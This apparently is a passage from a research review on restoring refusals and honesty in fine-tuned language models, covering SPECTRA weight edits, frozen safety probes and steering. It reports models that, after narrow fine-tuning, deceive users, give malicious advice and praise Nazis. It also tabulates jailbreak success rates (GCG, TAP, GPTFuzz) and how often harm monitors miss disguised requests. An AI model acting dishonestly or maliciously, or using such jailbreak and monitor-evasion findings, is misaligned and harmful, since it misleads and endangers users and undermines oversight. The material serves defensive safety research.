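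To test how much the choice of $\mathbf{k}$ matters, Sun and colleagues replaced it with the average input, so that nearly every text triggered the edit. Llama-2-7B-Chat then refused about as many jailbreaks as with the selective version (87.9% compared with 88.2%), but its average accuracy on three general tests was 21.8% rather than 28.0%. Triggering the edit selectively therefore seems to reduce the damage to other abilities.

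It is less clear how selective SPECTRA's projection is in practice. It keeps between half and three-quarters of the available directions, although Chhabra and colleagues call it low-rank. They also compute it from harmful texts alone. Harmless texts share much of the same grammar and vocabulary, so a good part of the activations they produce probably lies in the same subspace.

The strength can also be negative. In the example above, an output of (−2, 2) would give $\beta = -0.6$ and move the model away from refusing. If fine-tuning had shifted the output for a harmful request so that its strength was negative, SPECTRA would move the model even further from refusing. A related method in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) avoids this by setting the strength to zero whenever the component along the refusal direction is negative. But that cut-off isn't linear,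 so it can't be written into a weight matrix and has to run as extra code.

### Whose refusal direction to use

Chhabra and colleagues chose the direction by experiment. They extracted one direction from the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat and another from a version fine-tuned on medical data. The first came from layer 14 and the second from layer 13, so they tried each direction in each layer. To isolate the effect of this choice, they left out the projection $P$. They tested mainly against GCG, the jailbreak that relies on near-gibberish strings.

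| Direction | Edited layer | GCG attack success | Success with altered decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% | 18.4% |
| Aligned base model's | 13 | 4% | 10.8% |
| Aligned base model's | 14 | 20% | 11.6% |
| Medical version's | 13 | 25% | 16.4% |
| Medical version's | 14 | 27% | 18.6% |
| Difference between the two | 13 | 4% | 13.6% |

In the last column, the attacker changes the settings that control how the model picks its next word and leaves out the usual chat formatting.

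The best choice was the aligned model's direction in the layer where the medical model's own refusal direction was found. The difference between the two directions worked equally well against GCG but made the model comply with 3% of plain harmful requests, all of which it had refused before.

To explain this, Chhabra and colleagues measured how strongly the edit would act at the last token of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. With the base model's direction, the edit acted much more strongly on the harmful prompts, while with the medical model's direction it acted almost equally on both sets. This is a plausible reason for the gap in attack success, but the measurement doesn't separate the effect of the projection from that of the direction itself. The projection may add little, since the medical model ended up at 6% on GCG and 9.6% with altered decoding when it was used, about the same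 as without it. The projection is meant to limit side effects, but the researchers never measured false refusals with and without it.

All of these results come from one fine-tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues then used the best-performing combination for the other four versions without repeating the comparison.

### Results on medical, legal and financial models

The main experiments used five publicly available fine-tuned models, three based on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two on Gemma-2-9B-IT. GPTFuzz generates variations on existing jailbreak prompts, and TAP uses another language model to refine its attacks. The domain tests contain harmful requests from each model's own field, such as medicine.

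| Attack success | Llama 2, medical | Llama 2, law | Llama 2, finance | Gemma 2, medical | Gemma 2, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 21% → 0% |
| Altered decoding | 18.4% → 9.6% | 29.6% → 23.2% | 29.0% → 29.0% | 9.4% → 5.6% | 49.2% → 16.0% |
| GCG | 31% → 6% | 66% → 43% | 62% → 47% | 36% → 0% | 66% → 1% |
| GPTFuzz | 8.8% → 0% | 15.0% → 13.0% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 64.7% → 0% |
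| TAP | 22% → 0% | 58% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 8% → 10% |
| Domain requests | 28.8% → 11.6% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The Gemma results are excellent, especially for the finance model, which had lost the most safety. SPECTRA also reduced harmful answers to medical, legal and financial requests without safety data from those fields. GCG was a demanding test because the attack searched for new strings against the repaired models instead of reusing those that had worked before the repair.

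SPECTRA helped the legal and financial Llama models much less. TAP stopped working against them, but GCG still succeeded nearly half the time. Against the finance model, altered decoding and GPTFuzz succeeded exactly as often as before, and the improvement on domain requests was two answers out of 142.

All three Llama models already refused every plain harmful request before the repair, so SPECTRA mostly improved their resistance to jailbreaks. The paper doesn't give the aligned base models' scores on the same attacks, so some of the weaknesses may have existed before fine-tuning. In that case, SPECTRA added safety that the original models lacked.

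Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength and rank separately for each model, and they report how different strengths affected results on GCG, one of the final tests. They also took some of the prompts for finding the refusal direction from AdvBench, which also supplied the plain requests. The scores may therefore be somewhat better than a provider would get on entirely new prompts, but this can hardly explain a fall from 66% to 1%.

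Accuracy in the models' own fields barely changed. All four medical scores were identical. The law model gained 1.0 point on one legal test and lost 2.2 on the other. On financial questions, Llama gained 3.3 points and Gemma lost 1.3. General abilities were also stable, except in the finance version of Gemma, which fell from 91.0% to 86.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 80.5% to 77.0% on a test of logical inference. The general-ability scores all come in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per test, so changes of two or three points could easily be noise.

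A test of longer conversations was inconclusive. Across four skills and five models, nine scores rose, nine fell and two stayed the same. Gemma's score for remembering earlier instructions fell from 29.4% to 13.0% in the finance version and rose from 10.1% to 23.5% in the medical version. Neither of these large changes means much, because the models were very poor at these tasks to begin with.

### False refusals compared with rival methods

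Chhabra and colleagues also gave each model 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions before and after the repair, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count the refusals. They did the same with five other methods.

| Method | How it works | Average rise in false refusals | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | Adds a fixed vector at run time | 94.0 points | 88.9 to 98.5 |
| CAST | Adds a vector only to requests that resemble harmful ones | 61.9 | 55.8 to 65.9 |
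| Steer2Edit | Edits selected heads and neurons | 20.1 | 17.4 to 22.5 |
| SafeMERGE | Merges selected layers with a safer model | 15.0 | 11.2 to 19.1 |
| ROSI | Edits every output matrix | 7.5 | 5.7 to 9.5 |
| SPECTRA | Edits one layer | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.3 |

SPECTRA's own result is impressive, but its comparison with the other methods is weak because it leaves out attack success. Every method of this kind has a strength setting, and raising it generally makes the model refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found this pattern for many directions. The directions differ in how well they separate the two kinds of prompt at moderate strengths, but look nearly identical at high strengths. A fair comparison would therefore first set every method to the same attack success rate. A model whose refusal rate on harmless requests rises by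 94 points has been steered far too hard, and the same may be true of CAST. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which also tests CAST, searches for the best layer, threshold and direction of comparison for each model, because CAST works only if its check separates harmful from harmless requests.

The original SPECTRA and ROSI papers report smaller side effects than the new comparison does. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that ROSI raised the share of Alpaca requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 98.8% to 99.8%. In the new comparison, fine-tuned versions of the same model refused 6.9 to 9.5 percentage points more of these requests after ROSI was applied. Fine-tuning could have made the models more sensitive to the edit, but a different strength setting would explain the result just as well.

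The Alpaca test is especially lenient for SPECTRA, which also uses Alpaca prompts as its harmless examples when it extracts the direction. Chhabra and colleagues report no results on XSTest or OR-Bench. Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on the hard part of OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 60.1% of these prompts before any edit and 66.4% afterwards. A test on Alpaca prompts could miss an increase of that size.

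### The missing comparison with preference training

SPECTRA's main claimed advantage is that it replaces preference training, such as DPO, which Chhabra and colleagues say takes a lot of compute. Their experiments include no preference training or other safety training, so they can't show that SPECTRA makes models as safe as such training does, or how much compute it saves. They report about 300 GPU hours for all their experiments together but no time for a single repair. The edit itself surely takes much less compute than a DPO run, but the more relevant comparison may be with the one-example training of Zhang and colleagues, which took about 72 seconds.

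Sun and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They trained Llama-2 and Mistral models on the same refusals they had used to compute their steering vectors. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more jailbreaks, but it often greatly reduced accuracy, especially for Mistral, because the models began to refuse harmless requests. Rank-1 LoRA had almost no effect. The training was ordinary SFT on a small set of only refusals, whereas safety training normally includes harmless requests with helpful answers to prevent over-refusal. The experiment also started with aligned models rather than damaged ones.

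Weight edits, too, can weaken a model's other abilities. On Llama-2-70B-Chat, Steer2Edit raised refusals of jailbreaks from 66.6% to 97.0%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%.

### How invasive the edit is

SPECTRA is literally invasive because it changes the model's weights. In Llama-2-7B, the two edited matrices contain about 62 million weights, just under 1% of the model, and the edit can change nearly all of them. Chhabra and colleagues justify the projection partly by the need to protect a few weights that have an outsized influence on the model, but the projection limits which outputs trigger the edit and doesn't exempt any particular weight.

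In another sense, the edit is small. It has rank one in each matrix, so 19,200 numbers describe it completely: the refusal direction and one further vector per matrix. As with SafetyLock's bias edit, an operator who keeps these numbers can subtract the edit. Anyone else with the weights can remove it too, for example with Arditi and colleagues' method for deleting the refusal direction from a model's output matrices. That would erase SPECTRA's entire contribution, since all of it lies along that direction.

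### What a provider needs

To apply SPECTRA, a provider needs the weights of the fine-tuned version and its aligned base model. It also needs 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find the refusal direction, and a further set of harmful prompts with responses to build the projection. The provider finds the base model's direction only once, but must repeat the search on every fine-tuned version to select the layer to edit. ROSI needs no base model and only 50 pairs of prompts.

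The edit strength, $\alpha$, is difficult to choose because the best value differs between models. For the Llama models, it was between 0.07 and 0.1 for attention and between 0.03 and 0.05 for the MLP. For Gemma, it was 0.01 for attention, with no MLP edit. A provider therefore has to test several settings on each version, using both harmful and harmless requests.

The published formula also leaves some doubt about what these values mean. It uses the refusal direction at its original length, but an appendix refers to a direction scaled to length 1. With length 1, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 could change the output of Gemma's attention module by at most 1%, in one layer out of 42. That seems unlikely to be enough to cut GCG's success from 66% to 1%. With a direction of length 10, the same $\alpha$ would have 100 times the effect. Anyone reimplementing SPECTRA would need to settle this before copying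 the settings.

### Newer models and deliberate damage

The SPECTRA experiments used versions of Llama 2, from 2023, and Gemma 2, from 2024, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. All five versions tested had been customised for ordinary professional use. No other team has published a test of SPECTRA on newer models, or on models deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests.

A simpler version of the idea did poorly under those conditions. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmful examples and then added the original model's refusal direction back into the residual stream. They tried different groups of layers and four strengths. With the best setting, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 37% of harmful requests, compared with at least 92% before the fine-tuning. With one setting, Qwen2.5-14B refused 98%, almost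 exactly the original rate, but it then refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original model had refused.

SPECTRA might do better because its push depends on the input, but it might do worse because it can only amplify what the edited layer still writes along the refusal direction. In the medical Llama, ordinary fine-tuning had already removed about a quarter of that signal, and almost all of the loss came from earlier layers, which SPECTRA doesn't change.

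## Whether the original model's safety signals survive fine-tuning

SafetyLock and SPECTRA both rely on fine-tuned models still representing harmful requests much as the aligned base model does. Zhu and colleagues checked this in a single attention head. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues published the largest test so far, which covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight aligned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On standard test requests, the base model's safety signal survived almost perfectly at one point in the prompt but was often weaker a few tokens later.

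### Two places to read a request

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It starts to lay out a plan after LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refuses after the same training on GSM8K mathematics problems. The Alpaca version may no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or its activations may still separate them without triggering a refusal. These two faults need different repairs, and a refusal rate can't show which one a model has.

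Cao and colleagues tested this with *frozen probes*, which are logistic regressions on activations, like the probes SafetyLock uses to choose heads. They fitted one probe per layer on each aligned model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions with 288 new requests of each kind. Reusing the same probes matters because a repair prepared on the base model needs the information to stay in the same form, and a probe fitted afresh to each version would only show that it is still there in some form.

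Chat software wraps each request in a *template*, which adds a few fixed tokens to mark where the assistant's answer begins. The probes read activations at the request's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole request, and at the template's last token, from which it computes the first word of its answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations at the request's last token group requests by harmfulness, and those at the template's last token by whether the model refuses.

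Part of their evidence is causal. They took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally did not, even though it could make the model refuse the same requests without the question.

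### What survived in the 138 versions

The frozen probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 at the request's last token in every version. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result held even for a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

Because AUROC was close to 1 at both positions, Cao and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

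$$d' = \frac{\text{mean harmful score} - \text{mean harmless score}}{\text{spread of the scores}}.$$

Suppose that in the aligned model, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 10, with a spread of 1, so $d'$ is 10. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 5 and widens the spread to 1.25, $d'$ falls to 4, or 40% of its original value. A threshold of 5 now misses half the harmful requests, but a threshold of 2.5 would separate the two groups well because almost every harmful request still scores higher than almost every harmless one.

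In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. Similarly, at the template's last token, these versions kept a median of 38% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others. The aligned model's threshold flagged no harmless requests at this token, because only the activations for harmful requests had shifted. But it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

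On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful one, the bank-robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after Alpaca training, but only to 1.01 after GSM8K training. In versions with weakened refusals, the harmful requests that the model complied with had a median of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the request's last token, the ones it complied with were still at 0.95.

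These measurements show that the drift accompanies the loss of refusals, but not that it causes it. Guo and colleagues tried to establish causation by replacing a fine-tuned Llama's final-layer activation, at the point where the answer begins, with the aligned model's. This restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal words outscore compliant ones. But the model computes its first word directly from that activation, so the swap was almost bound to restore most of the margin.

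Their finding that a few safety examples can restore refusals is more informative. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0%. Ten examples could hardly teach a model to recognise every kind of harmful request, so the model had probably kept most of that knowledge, unless it had begun refusing far more requests of all kinds.

### Unfamiliar and reworded requests

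The near-perfect scores at the request's last token partly reflect the choice of test requests. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, so a probe can also tell them apart by differences in style between the collections. When Cao and colleagues used harmful and ordinary requests from other sources, AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 even in the aligned models. Versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the request's last token and 46% at the end of the template.

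The old thresholds also worked badly on unfamiliar requests, even before any fine-tuning. At the request's last token, the probes flagged only 27–51% of harmful requests from other sources. At the template's last token, they flagged 97–99% of these, but they also flagged 47–83% of the harmless prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, ran a harder test of harm monitors on 15 chat models in the form their developers released. The test used harmful requests reworded with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics, and harmless requests made to look suspicious. One monitor was Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. To make the comparison fair, they set each monitor's threshold to allow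 as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produced.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard at the request's last token | 23% |
| Classifier based only on word frequencies | 24% |
| Linear probe at the request's last token | 31% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 40% |
| Latent Guard at the template's last token | 44% |

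By contrast, all the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test requests. A near-perfect score on ordinary requests, including the one in the frozen-probe study, is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch disguised ones.

Latent Guard did best at the template's last token, but its score there largely followed the model's own decision to refuse. Part of its lead also came from refusals that the study's string matching had counted as answers. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens the decision to refuse, so this lead would probably shrink in a model weakened this way. Mishra and colleagues did not test fine-tuned versions, so it is unclear which token position would catch more harmful requests after fine-tuning.

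### What this suggests for the design of repairs

Cao and colleagues do not compare repairs, so any design lessons are inferences. The most direct is that a monitor built on the aligned base model should read activations at the request's last token, or have its threshold reset for each fine-tuned version. Lee and colleagues also found that a frozen probe's ranking largely survived fine-tuning on harmful data while its threshold failed. Resetting the threshold with only harmless prompts gave accuracies from 45% to 97%, so resetting may not be easy.

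The safety signal found at the request survives fine-tuning, which also strengthens the case for using one monitor across all versions of a model instead of a separate one for each, as in HyperSafe. A shared monitor would still have to handle unfamiliar and reworded requests.

Steering is difficult because harmful requests drift by very different amounts. In the Alpaca version of Llama, a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template's last token, and the model complied. A request about identity theft stayed at about 0.98, and the model refused. A fixed vector strong enough to return the first request to 0.65 would also move the average harmless request from 0 to 0.64, close to the harmful side.

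The fine-tuned model seems to still recognise harmful requests but fail to refuse them. A repair could check the model's activations at the request's last token and strengthen refusal only when the request looks harmful there, which might avoid many false refusals. This assumes that the probe measures something the model itself uses, which the study doesn't establish.

The frozen probes could also help a provider decide which versions need repair. Among versions of the same base model, those with less separation left at the template's last token tended to have weaker refusals (rank correlations of −0.69 to −0.93 between remaining separation and loss of refusal). Measuring the separation takes one pass over each test request, with no answers to generate or judge. But the levels aren't comparable between base models. Qwen3-32B versions with weakened refusals kept 57–76% of the separation, while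 some Gemma versions kept only 42–50% even though their compliance had risen by at most 8 points.

### Which customisation does the most damage

The kind of training data made a large difference. Cao and colleagues trained 21 LoRA versions on each of five datasets, using seven of the models and three random seeds:

| Training data | Versions with weakened refusals |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
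| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

The three GSM8K cases were all versions of OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points. Fine-tuning on a narrow task is therefore usually, but not always, safer than fine-tuning on a broad set of instructions.

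Updating every weight did more damage than using LoRA. The table combines results from Cao and colleagues with results from Guo and colleagues. The two groups used different harmful requests and different judges. The percentages in the table are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Study | Model and training data | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,600 instructions | 0.7% | 34–59% | 54–84% |
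| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 1,600 instructions | 3.1% | 23–34% | 41–71% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 from Alpaca | 6.2% | 2.4% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 from Alpaca | 6.2% | 44.8% | 71.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 100 from Alpaca | 7.3% | 4.5% | 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 from Alpaca | 7.3% | 9.1% | 57.9% |

Full fine-tuning in the second study was unusually harsh. After 5,000 examples, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA it was still 65.3%. A provider would reject a model that had lost so much general ability, so these results may exaggerate the gap for customised models in actual use. In the frozen-probe study, the signal at the request's last token survived full fine-tuning too.

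The safety signal also survived in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Fine-tuning on general instructions almost stopped this model from reasoning before it answered, so Cao and colleagues could not fairly compare its refusals before and after. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the signal would survive customisation by reinforcement learning.

### How the original safety training affects steering

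Developers use different methods to train chat models to refuse, and the choice of method could affect how well a later repair works. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026) on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained the pre-trained version of each model in three ways: with ordinary SFT, with SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and with ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers as DPO does. They then extracted a refusal direction from each resulting model and added it to that model's residual stream at several strengths.

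The table shows the effect of the highest strength, 20, on Gemma and Qwen. Jailbreak success is the share of 250 WildJailbreak prompts that produced a harmful answer. Where layers could be chosen, the results are for the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the other activations.

| Model | Safety training | Jailbreak success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
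| Gemma-2-9B | SFT with reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT with reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

After SFT with reasoning, steering halved jailbreak success in Gemma but had almost no effect in Qwen. After ordinary SFT, steering reduced jailbreak success far more in Qwen than in Gemma, but Qwen lost half of its MMLU accuracy. Much of that loss came from steering too hard. At strength 10, jailbreak success had already fallen to 15.6%, while MMLU accuracy was still 59.5%.

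The same strength of 10 cut Llama's MMLU accuracy from around 30% to between 0% and 4%, depending on the training method, which is far below chance. In Gemma with ordinary SFT, strength 10 had little effect, and jailbreak success only fell to 40.0%.

Repair can require steering some models towards refusal and others away from it. The ORPO version of Gemma resisted nearly all jailbreaks but refused 31.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Steering it away from refusal reduced this to 20.4%, while jailbreak success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

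Small differences between these results mean little, because each result comes from a single run. The ORPO models also learned from a different set of prompts, so the training method wasn't the only thing that varied. Nguyen and colleagues also tried steering single attention heads, with little success. In Llama, this produced faulty text even at strength zero, which should leave the model unchanged. That points to a software problem, so the test is weak evidence about SafetyLock, which shifts 24 heads in a model of this size.

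The main results still make it unlikely that a single steering recipe would work for all models. A provider that offers several base models would have to choose the layers and strength separately for each. Sharing a direction among versions of one base model is more plausible, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't transfer any direction between models. They found that refusal directions differed between training methods, and that the direction after SFT on reasoning differed most from the others in all three model families. A base model's direction may therefore fit less well after a customer fine-tunes the model on this kind of reasoning.

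## Repairing dishonest or malicious behaviour after narrow fine-tuning

The repairs discussed so far try to make a model refuse harmful requests again. Fine-tuning can also make a model give malicious or dishonest answers to ordinary questions. Because these questions are harmless, strengthening refusals does little to help, and neither does a monitor that reads only the prompt. Researchers have tried both retraining and steering on such models. Retraining needs very few examples, while how well steering works depends heavily on the chosen direction.

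### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, and it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow flaw to general misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

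*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

The loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became misaligned to a similar degree. Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many characters from their pre-training text, including villains. A villain is more likely to give bad advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character, and the model then misbehaves on other subjects too.

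Ordinary customisation probably makes models dishonest or malicious less often than it weakens their refusals. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, misalignment appeared on their tests once 75% of the code was insecure or 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. Training GPT-4o on real human-written data, including flawed answers, produced less than 1% misalignment as long as the model remained coherent.

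### How many corrective examples it takes

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the misalignment score is the percentage it marked as misaligned. The researchers also read some of the flagged answers to confirm that most were misaligned.

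OpenAI then continued training the insecure-code GPT-4o model on secure code, with four examples per step. According to its post *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 30 steps on 120 examples brought the misalignment score to 0%. The paper reports 35 steps, with 0.1% remaining because of a single ambiguous answer, and one of its tables gives 200 examples. Even 200 examples is only a thirtieth of the amount of insecure code used in the original fine-tuning.

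Correct health advice worked almost as well as secure code, leaving 0.5% after 35 steps. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. In a broader set of tests, some types of misbehaviour also remained above their original levels after 180 steps. Unrelated data therefore seem to stop the misbehaviour from spreading without fully removing the original flaw.

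Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested much longer retraining in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the usual questions almost disappeared. A system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the original training data, raised the rate about tenfold, though only to 0.41%. Most of these answers came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

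Mixing good examples into the harmful data left far more hidden misalignment. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts but 22.3% of prompts with the coding format. A provider that tests only ordinary prompts could easily miss this misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues used general conversations as corrective data. Secure code might remove more of the remaining misalignment because it resembles the prompts that trigger that misalignment. The main test by Wang and colleagues contains no such prompts, so their 0% result doesn't show whether secure code would work better.

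### Steering a model back to its usual persona

Wang and colleagues also looked for directions in GPT-4o's activations that control misalignment. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few directions from a large set (here, 2.1 million). One direction became much more active after harmful fine-tuning. It responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona".

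Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from damaged models made them safer. The repair almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but was less complete in the one trained on bad legal information. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. OpenAI calls steering with a single vector something of a "blunt instrument" compared with the subtler changes training can make.

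Adding back a direction that had become less active after harmful fine-tuning worked better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) tested the direction with the largest drop, which is normally active on the marker at the start of the assistant's answers and on clear, practical explanations. Restoring it reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every damaged model that OpenAI tested.

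In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models, and steering with them reduced misalignment nearly to its original level. This approach can therefore help open models too, but someone first has to train a sparse autoencoder for the base model and search it for useful directions.

### Honesty steering with a learned boundary

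A small set of contrasting answers can also be used to find a direction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) did this for honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as overlooking a security flaw, and a user asks about it. The model answers under two system prompts, one with instructions to admit the mistake and the other with instructions to deflect. A logistic regression on the average activations of the two sets of answers gives an honesty direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$ between honest and dishonest answers.

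For a token with activation $\mathbf{h}$, the position along this direction is $\rho = \mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. Fixed-strength steering moves every token by the same amount:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha d\,\hat{\mathbf{v}},$$

where $d$ is the gap between the average positions of honest and dishonest answers. The two newer methods leave a token alone unless it is on the dishonest side of the boundary ($\rho < m$). *Steer-to-Target-Projection* (StTP) moves such a token to a fixed target $s$:

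$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (s-\rho)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}, \qquad s=\mu_{\text{honest}}+\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{honest}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{honest}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{honest}}$ are the average and standard deviation of the honest answers' positions. *Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* (StMP) moves the token further the deeper it is on the dishonest side:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}.$$

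With $\alpha = 1$, StMP reflects the token across the boundary. Suppose honest answers average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, dishonest ones average 0, and the boundary is at 2. With $\alpha = 1$ for fixed-strength steering and StMP and $\alpha = 2$ for StTP, three tokens would move as follows:

| Position before | Fixed strength | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly dishonest) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
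| 1.8 (just below the boundary) | 5.8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 5 (clearly honest) | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The middle row matters most for side effects, because activations from ordinary text unrelated to honesty can easily fall just below the boundary. StTP then moves them a long way, while StMP barely changes them.

Herbster and colleagues tested all three methods on Llama-3.3-70B. In the first two rows of the table, a system prompt tells the model to be dishonest, and another model scores its answers from 0 to 100. Coherence covers fluency, grammar and structure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model's statements under pressure contradict the beliefs it states otherwise.

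| Measure | No steering | Fixed strength | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Coherence | 94 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| MASK honesty | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MMLU accuracy | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |

The model scored 93 for honesty with an honest system prompt and no steering, so none of the methods fully offset the malicious instruction. The researchers chose the steering layer and strength using the same tests that produced the scores in the first two rows. They kept these settings for MASK, so the MASK results are better evidence that the direction works on new questions.

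StTP made the model most honest but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, more than fixed-strength steering did. StTP moves only the tokens below the boundary, which was supposed to prevent such damage. According to Herbster and colleagues, many ordinary tokens in Llama fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so StTP shifts them unnecessarily. Their choice of $\alpha = 36$ probably made this worse, because it puts the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. The standard deviation is measured on averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still far outside the normal range.

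StMP lowered the MMLU score by only about three points, and StTP also preserved general abilities in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best layer to steer was about a third of the way through Llama but halfway through Qwen. Once the settings are known, steering barely slows the model. When handling one request at a time, Llama took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and at most 61.3 with it.

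### What honesty steering repairs

Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then tested the original model's honesty direction by using it to steer the damaged model.

| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | With StTP | With StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
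| MASK honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Steering made the model much more honest than the original, but about half of the misaligned answers remained. An honest model can still be harmful, for example by openly recommending a reckless investment. OpenAI's assistant direction may have done better because it targets the model's overall way of answering, although the two experiments used different models and training data.

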